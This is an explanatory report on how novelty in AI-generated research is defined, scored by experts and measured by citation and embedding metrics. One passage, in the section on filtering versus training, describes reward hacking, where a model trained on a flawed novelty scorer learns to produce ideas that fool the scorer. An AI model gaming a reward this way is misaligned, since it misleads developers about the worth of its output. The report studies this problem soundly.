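# Judging and Rewarding Novelty in Research Produced by AI Systems

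## What makes a research result new, and why is newness hard to score?

AI research systems generate research ideas, and some also run experiments, write proofs and draft papers. Each is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues, and can therefore answer questions, write code and work through long tasks. Developers generally want these systems to produce new results, since rediscovering known ones saves little work. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 17 such systems in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* and found that those with a stage for generating ideas almost always have a novelty check, a step for deciding whether an idea is new enough to pursue.

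Newness is hard to score because it depends on what other people have already done, and nobody has a complete list of that. Developers therefore score a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for newness. One common proxy is the distance between a proposal and the most similar published papers. Another is a second language model's assessment of the proposal.

### Novelty as a relation

A claim is novel relative to a given body of earlier work, at a given date, if nothing in that body at that date contains the claim. Adding work to the body or choosing a later date can make a new claim old, but never the reverse. Patent lawyers call the earlier work prior art, and AI researchers have borrowed the term.

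Liu and colleagues built an experiment on this dependence. They took papers from a 2026 machine-learning conference and reworded each one to look like a new proposal. They then ran a novelty check on each proposal twice, with the wording unchanged, giving the check a reference pool of at most 20 earlier papers to search. The check should reject the proposal as a copy when the pool includes the original paper, and accept it as new relative to the pool when the original is removed.

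Different choices of K give different grades of novelty, and three matter here. A result is new to the system that produced it if neither the system's training text nor its earlier outputs contain it. It is new to the published record if no publication contains it. It is new to everyone if nobody has it, even in unpublished drafts, notebooks or letters. A result that is new to everyone is also new to the record and to the system. But a result can be new to the record without being new to the system, because the system could have learned it from a user's unpublished draft. It is hard to tell from the output alone whether this has happened.

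Most of this literature uses a distinction drawn by the philosopher Margaret Boden. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden (2004) calls an idea psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, even if others had it before. An idea is historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody else has had it, "so far as we know". Her example is a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep with someone knitting up a frayed sleeve. The remark is not H-creative, because Shakespeare had the image first, but Boden still counts it as imaginative unless an adult had steered the conversation towards it.

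Machine-learning researchers often measure the psychological kind because they see no good way to measure the historical one. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, call H-creativity "nearly impossible to validate" outside a narrow set of known open problems, such as mathematical conjectures. *CreativeBench* (2026), a test of creativity in language models, also measures the psychological kind, by how far a model's solution lies from the model's own default answer. Albalak and colleagues add that the two kinds are converging because models absorb more and more of human knowledge. This seems a weak defence of their measurements, which compare an answer with sample answers to the same prompt, not with everything the model has absorbed.

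A P-score depends heavily on which proposals count as the same. In *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran six models for 100 rounds each on a task in which the model proposes a change to a program that trains a small language model, tests the change, and keeps it if the result improves. When two proposals counted as the same only if they set the same variables to the same values, between 84% and 96% of each model's proposals were new relative to its earlier ones. When they counted as the same if they changed the same variables, to any values, the share fell to between 22% and 48%. GPT-5.5's 100 proposals scored 96% under the first rule and 22% under the second.

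Zhao and colleagues also tried to measure historical novelty. They counted an idea as a departure from existing knowledge unless the model's written reasoning tied it to a specific outside source. By this measure, the four models they could test scored between 85% and 94%. The scores are probably better read as a measure of how rarely the models name a source, because a model can reproduce a well-known technique without mentioning where it comes from.

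### Anticipation and obviousness

Patent examiners have long had to decide whether things are new, and they use two separate tests. To anticipate a claim, a single earlier document must disclose "each and every element" of the claimed invention, arranged in the same way, according to the US patent office's guidance for examiners, *Detailed Discussion of AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(a) and (b)* (2013). The European Patent Office's *Guidelines for Examination* also forbid examiners to combine separate items of prior art when judging novelty.

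Patent law also requires that an invention not be obvious. Under the U.S. Code's *Conditions for patentability; non-obvious subject matter*, an inventor can't get a patent if the differences between the invention and the prior art would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, even if no earlier document describes the exact invention. The European Patent Office treats novelty and non-obviousness as separate criteria, and its examiners consider obviousness only after finding that the invention is new.

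The USPTO's *35 U.S.C. 102 & 103 Workshop* (2018), which trains patent examiners, uses a skin treatment as an example. The claim covers enough of the drug indomethacin to inhibit prostaglandin synthesis, plus a "Compound A" that carries the drug into the skin. An earlier document describes applying the same mixture to inflamed skin, with enough of the drug to reduce inflammation, but does not mention prostaglandins. The claim is still not new, because the drug reduces inflammation by inhibiting prostaglandin synthesis. Another document reports success with a different carrier, Compound C, and adds that the similar Compound A might be worth considering. That suggestion is too tentative to show that the claim lacks novelty, though an examiner could use it to argue that the claim was obvious.

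Novelty in the sense defined above is the absence of anticipation. A reviewer who complains that a paper is "not novel" may well mean that it is obvious, in that any competent person in the field could have written it next, even though nobody has published it. The difference matters for AI research systems because a combination of two known methods will often be unanticipated but still obvious. Novelty also depends on how broad the claim is. According to the USPTO manual, a document that describes a single instance of a broadly claimed invention anticipates the whole claim. Anyone can therefore make a claim new by narrowing it until it excludes every earlier instance, which is roughly how GPT-5.5 could score 96% by varying values within the same few variables.

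Nobody can list everything that already exists. Patent law manages this problem by putting the burden on the patent office. An applicant is entitled to a patent "unless" the office produces prior art. Even a perfect search on the filing date would not be conclusive, because another inventor's earlier application may still be secret on that date and can count against the claim once it is published.

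### Correctness, importance and surprise

People who praise a result as novel often mean that it is correct, important or surprising. Examples from astronomy show that a result can have any one of these four merits without the others. A wrong brightness for a star that nobody had catalogued is new but has none of the other merits. A sunrise time copied from an old almanac is merely correct. The doctrine that the sun circles the earth was old, false and expected, but it was important because astronomers built on it for more than a thousand years. The nineteenth-century newspaper hoax about winged people on the moon was false, led nowhere and is no longer new, but it can still surprise a reader who meets it for the first time.

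Definitions of creativity usually combine several of these. Boden's requires an idea to be new, surprising and valuable. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) uses two components, novelty and "valueness", the second of which covers whether an idea is correct, plausible, feasible or useful. A single score for creativity therefore mixes qualities that need different evidence. A program can check a calculation, and may be able to check a proof, without reference to the rest of the literature. Surprise depends on what a particular reader expected, and Boden distinguishes surprise at an unlikely event, at an idea that turns out to fit a familiar way of thinking, and at an idea that had seemed impossible.

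### Why novelty resists direct scoring

A single earlier document can refute the claim that a result is new, but nothing in the result itself can confirm it. For example, a public website lists problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and at the end of October 2025 it marked 685 of 1,105 as open. Sawhney and Sellke, in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), explain that "open" means, roughly, that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a later project in which an AI system and human experts went through 700 of the "open" problems and classed 13 as addressed. The system appeared to have found new solutions to five of these, and the literature already contained solutions to the other eight.

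Novelty is hard to establish even in a favourable case such as Erdős problem 728. In January 2026 an AI system called Aristotle produced a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This check could establish that the proof was correct, once people had settled whether the system had solved the intended version of the problem, but there was no equivalent check for novelty. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a forum participant with a strong record of finding earlier solutions to problems credited to AI searched for one here and found none. It claims only that no prior literature has been found, and concedes that "it is impossible to disprove the possibility" that some exists.

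Paraphrase makes the search harder, because a document that refutes a claim of novelty may share hardly any words with it. When Liu and colleagues disguised published papers as new proposals, they required that at most 2% of the six-word sequences in the disguise also occur in the original. The disguises ranged from a change of voice to a version that started from a different theoretical position and reordered the whole argument. The researchers kept this heaviest version only if a language model confirmed that the core contributions were still the same. A program that compares wording would find almost nothing in common between a disguise and its original, and one that compares meaning needs a rule for how much the details must differ before two ideas count as different.

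Most good papers make several claims, and only some of them are new. Liu and colleagues collected 160 submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in which a reviewer had attributed one of the paper's contributions to earlier work. The conference accepted 62 of them. Some reviewers may have been wrong, as experts often disagree about novelty, but a disputed contribution clearly did not rule out acceptance. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A mathematician commenting in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) objected that the AI-written paper did not properly reference a history of closely related ideas. The disproof can be new even if many of the ideas behind it are not. A single score for the whole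 paper doesn't show which parts are new, so some newer checks assess each claim separately.

Importance is hard to use as a substitute for newness, even if important work is seldom a copy, because it can take decades to recognize and a developer training a model can't wait that long. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on peas in 1866, and biologists took them up only around 1900. Standards also shift in the meantime; Boden notes that values change, vary between cultures and provoke disputes within them.

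Distance from published work can be measured immediately, but random text is also unlike anything in print. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 possible strings of twenty words, so a string drawn at random is almost certain to be both new and worthless. *Creativity in AI* (2024) reports the standard reply among theorists, that creativity must also require value in order to screen out "original nonsense". Boden similarly argues that a computer program can keep pairing ideas indefinitely, and that the hard part is telling which pairs are interesting.

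### Filtering outputs and training the model

A developer with an imperfect novelty score can use it in two ways. The first is to filter ideas. The system generates many ideas, the ideas are ranked by score, and people or programs work with the best ones. The model that produced them does not change. Most novelty checks in AI research systems work this way, as do the search and sampling methods that Shahhosseini and colleagues describe, which draw more candidates from a model.

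The other is to train. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) to make outputs with high rewards more likely. Albalak and colleagues use a common version that compares several answers to the same prompt. The procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If four answers receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the results are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Training then makes the last answer more probable and the others less probable. It does this whether the 1.0 went to a good idea or to one that was scored too highly by mistake.

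A scorer that wrongly gives top marks to one idea in a hundred will let through about ten bad ideas when used to filter 1,000. This can be serious if the batch had only ten good ideas, and it gets worse the more ideas a developer generates for each one kept. But filtering doesn't change the model, so the next batch will contain bad ideas at the same rate. If the scorer's marks are instead used as a reward in training, the model learns to produce more of the ideas that fool the scorer, and these may come to dominate if they are easier to produce than good ones. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the model raises the reward without achieving what the designers meant the reward to measure.

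Rewarding a model for an original idea makes it more likely to repeat that idea, which stops being new once it has appeared. Rewards for correctness don't have this problem, because a correct answer to a sum stays correct when repeated. Albalak and colleagues, who call this problem the creative paradox, propose leaving the answering model unchanged and training a second model to write short hints for it, so that the reward reinforces a way of prompting for ideas rather than the ideas themselves.

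## How well do human experts judge novelty?

Developers usually check a novelty score by comparing it with the opinions of researchers in the field, but those opinions also contain errors. Three studies give some idea of how large the errors are. Two, by a group at Stanford University, used strangers as reviewers. In the third, a much larger study from June 2026, scientists rated ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers.

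### Rating proposals blind

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the field that works on language models, to write one research idea each. They also had a language model write ideas on the same topics, and 79 researchers reviewed ideas from both sources without knowing which was which. All the ideas concerned prompting, meaning ways of wording instructions to a language model, because the group wanted projects cheap enough to carry out later. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024 and has since replaced several times, so the comparison between people and AI is out of date, but the evidence about the reviewers is less dated.

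To keep reviewers from guessing which ideas came from AI, the group used the same template for every idea and had a language model rewrite them all in one style. In a small test, experts trying to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right half the time, no better than chance. The reviewers saw three sets of 49 ideas: the human ideas, the AI ideas that an automatic ranker placed highest, and AI ideas that the study's first author picked by hand. Seventeen ideas were in both AI sets.

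Reviewers scored novelty from 1 to 10. A 5 meant that the idea differed from existing ones but not enough for a new paper, and a 6 meant that it probably differed enough. Under the instructions, everything that had appeared online before July 2024 counted as existing work, but each reviewer compared the idea only with work they remembered or could find. They spent 32 minutes on average on a review, which also covered four other scores. One reviewer called a combination of two well-studied techniques reasonably novel if nobody had combined them before, and added that they did not know of anyone who had.

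Reviewers gave the human ideas an average novelty score of 4.84, the automatically ranked AI ideas 5.64, and the hand-picked AI ideas 5.81. The gap remained when Si and colleagues treated each idea, rather than each review, as one data point. It also remained when they compared the scores each reviewer gave to human and AI ideas, so a few lenient reviewers do not explain it.

The experts probably did not submit their best ideas. In a follow-up survey, 37 of the 49 said they had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The AI ideas were selected as the best of 4,000 short drafts per topic. The result therefore compares one model's better ideas with a group of researchers' middling ones. Some reviewers also remarked that a human idea was unlikely to be groundbreaking but would probably work, which suggests that not all the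 writers were aiming for novelty.

### How far reviewers agree

To measure agreement, Si and colleagues randomly split the reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarter of the ideas, and checked how often the other half's scores put an idea on the same side. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, reviewers agreed 66.0% of the time in a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 71.9% of the time on language-model papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. The group thinks agreement was lower for ideas because reviewers had to imagine the results, which conference reviewers can see.

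Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, calculated a similar figure from 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences. They paired papers from the same conference and ranked each pair by one reviewer's score for each paper, then again by another reviewer's score for each paper. The two rankings agreed 61.0% of the time. The two papers usually had different reviewers, so a strict reviewer on one and a lenient reviewer on the other could reverse the order. The figure therefore probably understates how often two people who had each read both papers would agree.

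None of these percentages is specific to novelty, but the published spread of novelty scores in the 2024 study allows a rough estimate of how much reviewers agreed about it. The 119 individual scores for human ideas had a variance of about 3.2, and each idea had 2.4 reviews on average. Averaging the scores for each idea would have left the variance at 3.2 if its reviewers had agreed perfectly, and cut it to about 1.3 if their scores had been unrelated. The variance of the averages was about 1.6, much closer to the figure for unrelated scores. The same calculation shows somewhat more agreement about the automatically ranked AI ideas and none about the hand-picked ones. Part of the reason for the low agreement is surely that the ideas were all fairly similar in quality. Reviewers would agree more if half the ideas were plain copies of published papers.

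The average score for a set of ideas is much less noisy than the score for a single idea. Each set had more than 100 reviews, so the standard error of its average is around 0.17, and a gap of 0.8 between sets is very unlikely to be due to chance. The scores can therefore show a difference between two sets even if they are a poor guide to any one idea, as long as the reviewers' errors are not biased towards one set.

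### Rating the same ideas after the research is done

Errors of that kind seem to have occurred. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers, randomly assigned each an idea from their preferred topics, and paid them to carry it out. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote up their experiments as short papers. A panel of 58 reviewers then scored the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

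| Source of idea | Ideas carried out | Novelty as a proposal | Novelty as a paper | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 19 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.08 |
| Language model | 24 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −0.02 |

The average score for the AI ideas fell by about a point, while the average for the human ideas hardly changed. This left the human ideas slightly ahead, but by a margin well within chance. Participants received their ideas at random, so the fall is not just regression to the mean from selecting the highest-scoring ideas.

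The ideas had barely changed. Participants could alter details of the experiments, such as the choice of datasets, but could not substantially change the proposed method. One participant had to drop a dataset that did not exist. Carrying out an idea does not make it less novel relative to a fixed body of earlier work, so at least one of the two sets of scores must have measured something besides novelty.

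Reviewers of the finished papers could count work published up to December 2024 as earlier work, five months later than the previous cutoff. This later cutoff could explain the result only if other researchers had published far more of the AI ideas than of the human ones in those five months, which seems unlikely.

A more plausible explanation is that reviewers of proposals gave some credit for promise. Several wrote that they were assuming the method would work, and in the 2024 study novelty scores correlated with excitement scores at 0.72. When a method failed to beat simple alternatives, its novelty score may have fallen along with its other scores. The wording of the scale made this easier, because an 8 for novelty required major differences from all existing ideas in 2024, but in 2025 it also required insights or approaches that "significantly advance the topic".

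Another possibility is that a finished paper shows more clearly what a method does. Reviewers had complained that some AI proposals were vague about implementation, and a vague method with an unfamiliar name can look more different from existing work than it does once somebody has written the code. If this is what happened, the later scores are more accurate. The follow-up does not distinguish between the two explanations, and both may be true.

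The correlations in the table are close to zero for both human and AI ideas. Even among the human ideas, whose average score was stable, the highest-scoring proposals did not generally become the highest-scoring papers. Disagreement between reviewers alone would produce a weak correlation, and with so few ideas the true correlation could be as high as about 0.4. Still, a proposal's novelty score seems to be poor evidence of how novel other experts will find the finished work. In this study, the proposal scores were also too generous to the AI ideas. These findings are limited to 43 projects about prompting, with AI ideas from a single model.

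### Authors rating ideas from their own papers

Bao and colleagues collected far more ratings by asking scientists who had recently written papers. They took 121,640 preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A language model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed and the factual background. The researchers discarded extracts that gave away the paper's own hypothesis, then asked 26 models to propose hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. They invited 112,101 scientists to rate the proposed hypotheses, and 6,749 took part. Of those participants, 5,259 supplied the 25,139 complete sets of ratings.

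Each author received five hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another, and scored each from 1 to 9 on four scales:

- Novelty: how far the hypothesis adds new elements "beyond the input".
- Feasibility: how far one could design a concrete experiment to test it.
- Probability: how likely it is to be true, even without an experiment.
- Favourability: how willing the author would be to adopt it.

In the definition of novelty, "input" means the puzzle and background that the models received. A hypothesis could therefore deserve a 9 even if somebody had published it years earlier, as long as the extract did not mention it. Many authors would presumably mark down an idea they recognised, but the scale did not require them to. The ratings are much better evidence of what scientists like in an idea than of whether the idea is missing from the literature.

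Bao and colleagues found that scientists' willingness to adopt an idea rose more with how likely they thought it was to be true than with how new they thought it was. The study compared ideas rated by the same scientist, so that differences in how generously scientists rated would not distort the results. Each extra point for probability was associated with an extra 0.31 points of willingness to adopt the idea, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty.

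They also preferred ideas that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar content close together. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of closeness, is near 1 for texts with almost the same content and near 0 for unrelated ones. Among ideas with equal scores for novelty, feasibility and probability, an extra unit of similarity to the author's own hypothesis was associated with 1.28 more points of willingness. Bao and colleagues call similarity the strongest single driver of adoption, but the comparison is misleading. A whole unit of similarity is roughly the difference between an unrelated idea and an identical one, whereas the other figures are for one point on a nine-point scale. A more ordinary difference of 0.1 would correspond to about 0.13 points, about as much as one point of novelty.

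Ideas close to the author's own also scored higher for probability and feasibility, and lower for novelty. These differences are not all bias, because authors have often tested the hypothesis in their paper and may have good evidence that a similar one is true. A similar hypothesis is also certainly less new to them. Their remaining preference for such ideas, after allowing for the other scores, is harder to defend, though it may partly reflect factors the scales left out, such as whether the idea suits their laboratory's equipment.

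Social scientists gave the AI ideas lower scores for novelty, feasibility and probability than other scientists did. Bao and colleagues suggest that models do worse in fields with competing interpretations and no consensus to imitate. Social scientists may also be stricter raters, and the study cannot rule this out because researchers rated only ideas from their own field. Senior researchers were less willing to adopt AI ideas, especially in the social sciences, but seniority made no clear difference to the novelty scores.

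The evidence is weak for the paper's further claim that social scientists prize surprise. Researchers in every field gave novelty about the same weight. Social scientists were a little more tolerant of unlikely ideas, since a one-point higher probability score went with a willingness score about 0.27 points higher in the social sciences and about 0.33 points higher in biology and medicine.

### Is an author a good judge of ideas that extend their own work?

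The reason to ask authors is that they know the problem better than almost anyone. They have read the closest papers and may remember approaches their group tried and abandoned, which a literature search would not find. Nearly all the authors who replied confirmed that the extracted puzzle and background were accurate, which an outsider with half an hour would often struggle to check.

However, much of this knowledge concerns whether an idea would work. *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), an earlier attempt at personalised ratings, had 110 leaders of research groups score AI ideas tailored to them from "not interesting" to "very interesting". They gave about a quarter of the ideas a 4 or 5 out of 5. Researchers are the best judges of what interests them, but not always of what is novel, because an idea that extends a biologist's paper may belong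 to a part of chemistry that the biologist has never read about.

Authors also have a stake in how the hypotheses are rated, since a good extension makes their paper more important and a good rival explanation may make it less so. Their ratings can rarely be checked against a second opinion, because each hypothesis normally went only to an author of the paper behind it. The 25,139 sets of ratings therefore can't be used to calculate how far two experts would have agreed.

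About 6% of the invited scientists took part. They were similar to the rest in career length, publications, citations and past use of AI, and adjusting for the likelihood of replying made little difference to the results. The comparison did not include attitudes towards AI, and people with strong views about it may have been more likely to reply.

For these reasons, an author is probably a good judge of whether an idea is sensible and worth the effort. Their judgement of whether it is new is probably useful but incomplete, because even a well-read author may not recognise an idea that already exists.

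### Repetition that raters do not see

An expert who rates ideas one at a time cannot tell how often a model repeats the same idea. Si and colleagues found that of the 4,000 drafts their model wrote on each topic, only about 200 were distinct, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier drafts and told the model not to repeat them. The share of duplicates among new drafts rose as the run went on. They counted two drafts as duplicates if their cosine similarity was above 0.8. "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" therefore counted as different ideas because their similarity was 0.77, although both prompt a model to consider several answers at once and weigh them.

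Different models also propose similar hypotheses. Bao and colleagues compared the hypotheses that different models proposed for each paper and found the most similarity among non-reasoning models, which answer without first working through the problem. Reasoning models covered a wider range, but the researchers could not say whether that range was wider or narrower than that of human ideas. Every model was less likely than the scientists to propose that an effect does not exist. The models tested included o3, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1, all from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

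In both studies, the researchers removed near-duplicates before experts saw the ideas. This sensibly spared the experts from reviewing the same proposal repeatedly, but it means that the novelty scores cover only a selection of the ideas generated. A scientist might reasonably give a hypothesis 7 out of 9 for novelty without knowing that a dozen other models had proposed it for the same paper.

### What expert ratings can be used for

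Expert ratings are a usable but noisy reference. With a hundred or more reviews on each side, they can show that experts find one set of ideas more novel than another, and developers can use them to notice when an automatic score has little relation to expert opinion. They are much less reliable for choosing between two individual ideas, especially if each has only two or three reviews and no results yet. A language model judge can't be expected to match such scores closely, because the experts disagree with each other.

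Expert judgments of novelty cannot serve as ground truth. More reviewers would reduce the noise, but they would not correct a mistake that all of them share. For example, every reviewer may miss an obscure earlier paper with the same idea and give the idea a high score. The 2025 results suggest that reviewers of proposals can also share a tendency to overrate one kind of idea.

Averaging scores can also hide evidence that an idea is not novel. Suppose one reviewer gives an idea a 2 and links to a paper that they say contains it, while another, who does not know the paper, gives it an 8. The average is 5, which on the 2024 scale means the idea has some differences from existing work. But if the paper does contain the idea, the 8 is wrong. In the 2024 study, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to explain why an idea was not novel. A developer who keeps only the scores loses these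 links, which other people could have checked more easily than a bare score.

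## Can novelty be computed from the published record?

An AI research system can generate thousands of ideas, far more than experts have time to review, so developers would like to compute novelty from databases of published papers. Researchers who study science have proposed many metrics. Some use a paper's reference list, some use the papers that later cite it, and others compare its text with earlier texts. Most measure something that often accompanies novelty, such as an unusual mix of sources or a topic few people have written about, and do not check whether an earlier paper contains the same claim.

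### Unusual pairs of cited journals

Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) started from the idea that new work often combines existing knowledge in unusual ways. Their metric has four steps:

1. List every pair of journals in a paper's reference list.
2. Count how often papers published that year cite each pair together.
3. Shuffle the citations at random many times, without changing how many references each paper has or how often others cite it, and count the pairs again.
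4. Subtract the average shuffled count from the real count, and divide by the standard deviation of the shuffled counts.

If the actual papers cite two journals together 40 times, while the shuffled versions average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, the pair scores −4, which means it is much rarer than chance would produce. A paper with 30 references has 435 pairs, so the researchers summarised each paper with two numbers. The median score measures how conventional its typical pair is, and the 10th percentile measures how unusual its rarer pairs are. Papers with mostly conventional pairs and a few very unusual ones were about twice as likely as average to become highly cited.

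Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) count only pairs of journals that no earlier paper has cited together. Each new pair adds one minus the similarity of the two journals to a paper's score. Similarity depends on how often papers cite the two journals alongside the same other journals. A paper with two new pairs, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.2, scores 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9. The original version also drops pairs that later papers do not reuse, to screen out accidental ones. Unlike Uzzi's metric, it therefore cannot score a paper on the day it appears.

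Journals are a rough proxy for ideas. A new proof in number theory may cite only number theory journals, and a routine paper can produce an unusual journal pair by citing an unrelated journal in passing. Neither metric can score a research idea on its own, because it has no reference list.

### The disruption index

The disruption index, also called the CD index, depends on whether later researchers cite a paper instead of the work it built on. It divides later papers into three groups:

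- n_i is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- n_j is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- n_k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

The index is D = (n_i − n_j)/(n_i + n_j + n_k). With counts of 30, 10 and 60, D = (30 − 10)/100 = 0.2. The index runs from −1, when every later paper cites the paper together with its sources, to 1, when every later paper cites it without its sources. A large n_k brings D closer to zero. If n_k were 960, D would be 0.02. The Brighter Side's *Scientists find a new way to detect scientific breakthroughs* (2026) reports that real scores often clump near zero.

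A single reference can greatly change a paper's disruption score. In November 1974 two teams announced the discovery of the same particle in the same journal issue, and their papers cited each other, so later papers that cited both counted as building on old work. According to Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption*, the mutual citation moved the two papers from the top 4% of disruption scores to the bottom 1%. Suppose the paper in the worked example had also cited a paper announcing the same discovery, and 25 of the 30 papers in the first group had cited that second paper too. The counts would become 5, 35 and 60, and D would fall from 0.2 to −0.3.

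Kim, Kojaku and Ahn published a newer measure in 2026. It gives each paper two positions on a map of the citation network, one based on the work the paper draws on and one based on the work that draws on it, and the score is the distance between them. The measure places both 1974 papers in the top 7%, and it is more strongly associated with Nobel-winning papers than the older index is.

Neither measure can score a new output, because both need years of later citations. They also measure something other than novelty, since a new result may add to a field without displacing anything. Under the formula, a copy of an old paper would score a perfect 1 as soon as anybody cited it if the copy listed no references, because n_j and n_k would both be zero. Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 3*, reports that researchers still disagree about what the index shows even when they apply it to the history of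 science.

### Distance between texts

Text-based metrics can score an idea as soon as somebody writes it down. A program converts the idea and a large collection of earlier abstracts into embeddings, then measures how far the idea lies from its nearest neighbours. A common distance measure is one minus the cosine similarity. The simplest scores are the distance to the closest paper or the average distance to the closest few.

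Raw distances are hard to compare between fields, because papers lie closer together in some fields than in others. *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a solution called relative neighbour density, which compares an idea with the papers nearest to it. For the idea and each of these neighbours, the method calculates the average distance to that text's own nearest papers. A larger average means emptier surroundings. The score is the percentage of neighbours whose average is no larger than the idea's.

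Suppose an idea's average distance is 0.30, and its five nearest papers have averages of 0.18, 0.22, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.35. Four of the five are no higher than 0.30, so the idea scores 80. In a field where every distance is half as large, the idea's average would be 0.15 but its score would still be 80. The researchers used 100 neighbours instead of five, calculated each average from the 50 nearest papers, and searched a database of about 28 million papers.

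Relative neighbour density was tested on how well it separates novel papers from others. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen novel paper scores higher than a randomly chosen non-novel one, so guessing gives 0.5. On a test that mixed medicine with machine learning, relative neighbour density scored 0.795. The best language model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 0.597 when given ten similar papers to compare. A plain average distance to the five nearest papers scored 0.362, worse than guessing. On machine-learning papers alone, however, the plain average scored 0.856, slightly better than relative neighbour density at 0.820.

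These results depend heavily on how the researchers labelled papers as novel. No expert compared the papers in the mixed test with earlier work. The "novel" papers were 66 recent articles from *Nature Medicine*, and the "non-novel" papers were the 99 most cited from the NeurIPS conferences of 2015 to 2020. One of those 99 was *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind most current language models. Its ideas are not new today, but a metric can detect that because thousands of similar papers have followed. A novelty check for an AI research system has the harder task of catching a new proposal that repeats an obscure earlier paper, and the test contained no such cases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their non-novel examples may be too easy to recognise, though they also suggest using the metric as a reward in training.

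The mixed test also drew all its novel papers from medicine and all its non-novel ones from machine learning. The plain average probably did so badly because medical papers lie closer together, and it might have done very well if the fields had been swapped. The ranking method seems to remove this difference between fields. But if it gives every field the same spread of scores, as its designers argue it should, it cannot show that one field is producing more novel work than another.

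### Why citations and review scores are poor tests

Developers of novelty metrics have often tested them against citations, prizes or reviewers' scores, because there is no list of papers with known degrees of novelty. A metric that predicts citations may be useful, but citations also depend on whether a paper is correct, useful, well timed or by somebody famous. If a metric doesn't match citation counts, either could be the inaccurate measure of novelty.

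Review scores have a similar problem, even when the form asks specifically about novelty. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) selected 200 submissions to ICLR from 2022 and 2023, when reviewers scored novelty separately from their overall recommendation. Reviewers had agreed that 100 of these papers were high in technical novelty and that the other 100 were low. The conference had accepted 88 of the high-novelty papers and rejected 99 of the low-novelty ones. Novelty may well have helped papers get in, but reviewers probably also gave higher novelty scores to papers they liked for other reasons. A metric that measured only general quality would match these novelty scores well.

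One of the eight systems they compared with the reviewers, RAG-Novelty, seems to do roughly that. It has a language model score a paper from 1 to 10 using its title and abstract and the average date and similarity of related papers. Its scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the reviewers' technical novelty scores, while the other seven systems' correlations were between −0.12 and 0.18. When the researchers replaced the information about related papers with information meant for a different submission, the correlation hardly changed. When they added an exact copy of a paper to the reference pool, the system lowered its score only 28% of the time. The system that agreed best with reviewers therefore made almost no use of the earlier work supplied to it. The language model may have learned some of the literature in training, so its scores could still contain some information about novelty, but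 agreement with reviewers is not good evidence that they do.

### Testing metrics with axioms

Liu and Zhai propose a way to test novelty scores without anyone having to judge how novel a paper is. They change the reference pool and check whether the score moves in the direction it should. Researchers did something similar in the earlier experiment with disguised conference papers, running each check with and without the original in the pool. The first version of the benchmark, from April 2026, states eight requirements, which its designers call axioms.

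They applied the axioms to ten topics in AI research: three in language processing (code generation, language understanding and hallucination), four in computer vision (scene understanding, optical flow, novel view synthesis and 3D object detection), and three in biomedical AI (drug discovery, medical image analysis and EEG). They tested 100 of the roughly 1,200 to 1,900 papers in each topic.

They compared four text metrics: distance to the nearest paper, relative neighbour density, SemNovel and FastTextLOF. SemNovel adds up distances on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, and FastTextLOF compares how isolated a paper's title is with how isolated its neighbours' titles are. The table gives the percentage of papers for which each metric's score moved correctly. Guessing would give about 50% on most rows and about 17% on the fourth, which requires three scores to be in the right order.

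| Change to the reference pool | The score should | Nearest paper | Relative density | SemNovel | FastTextLOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a copy of the paper | fall | 100 | 99 | 44 | 44 |
| Add a paraphrase | fall | 99 | 97 | 41 | 44 |
| Add fragments of its abstract to similar papers | fall | 74 | 73 | 49 | – |
| Lengthen those fragments from one sentence to two, then four | fall each time | 31 | 6 | 14 | – |
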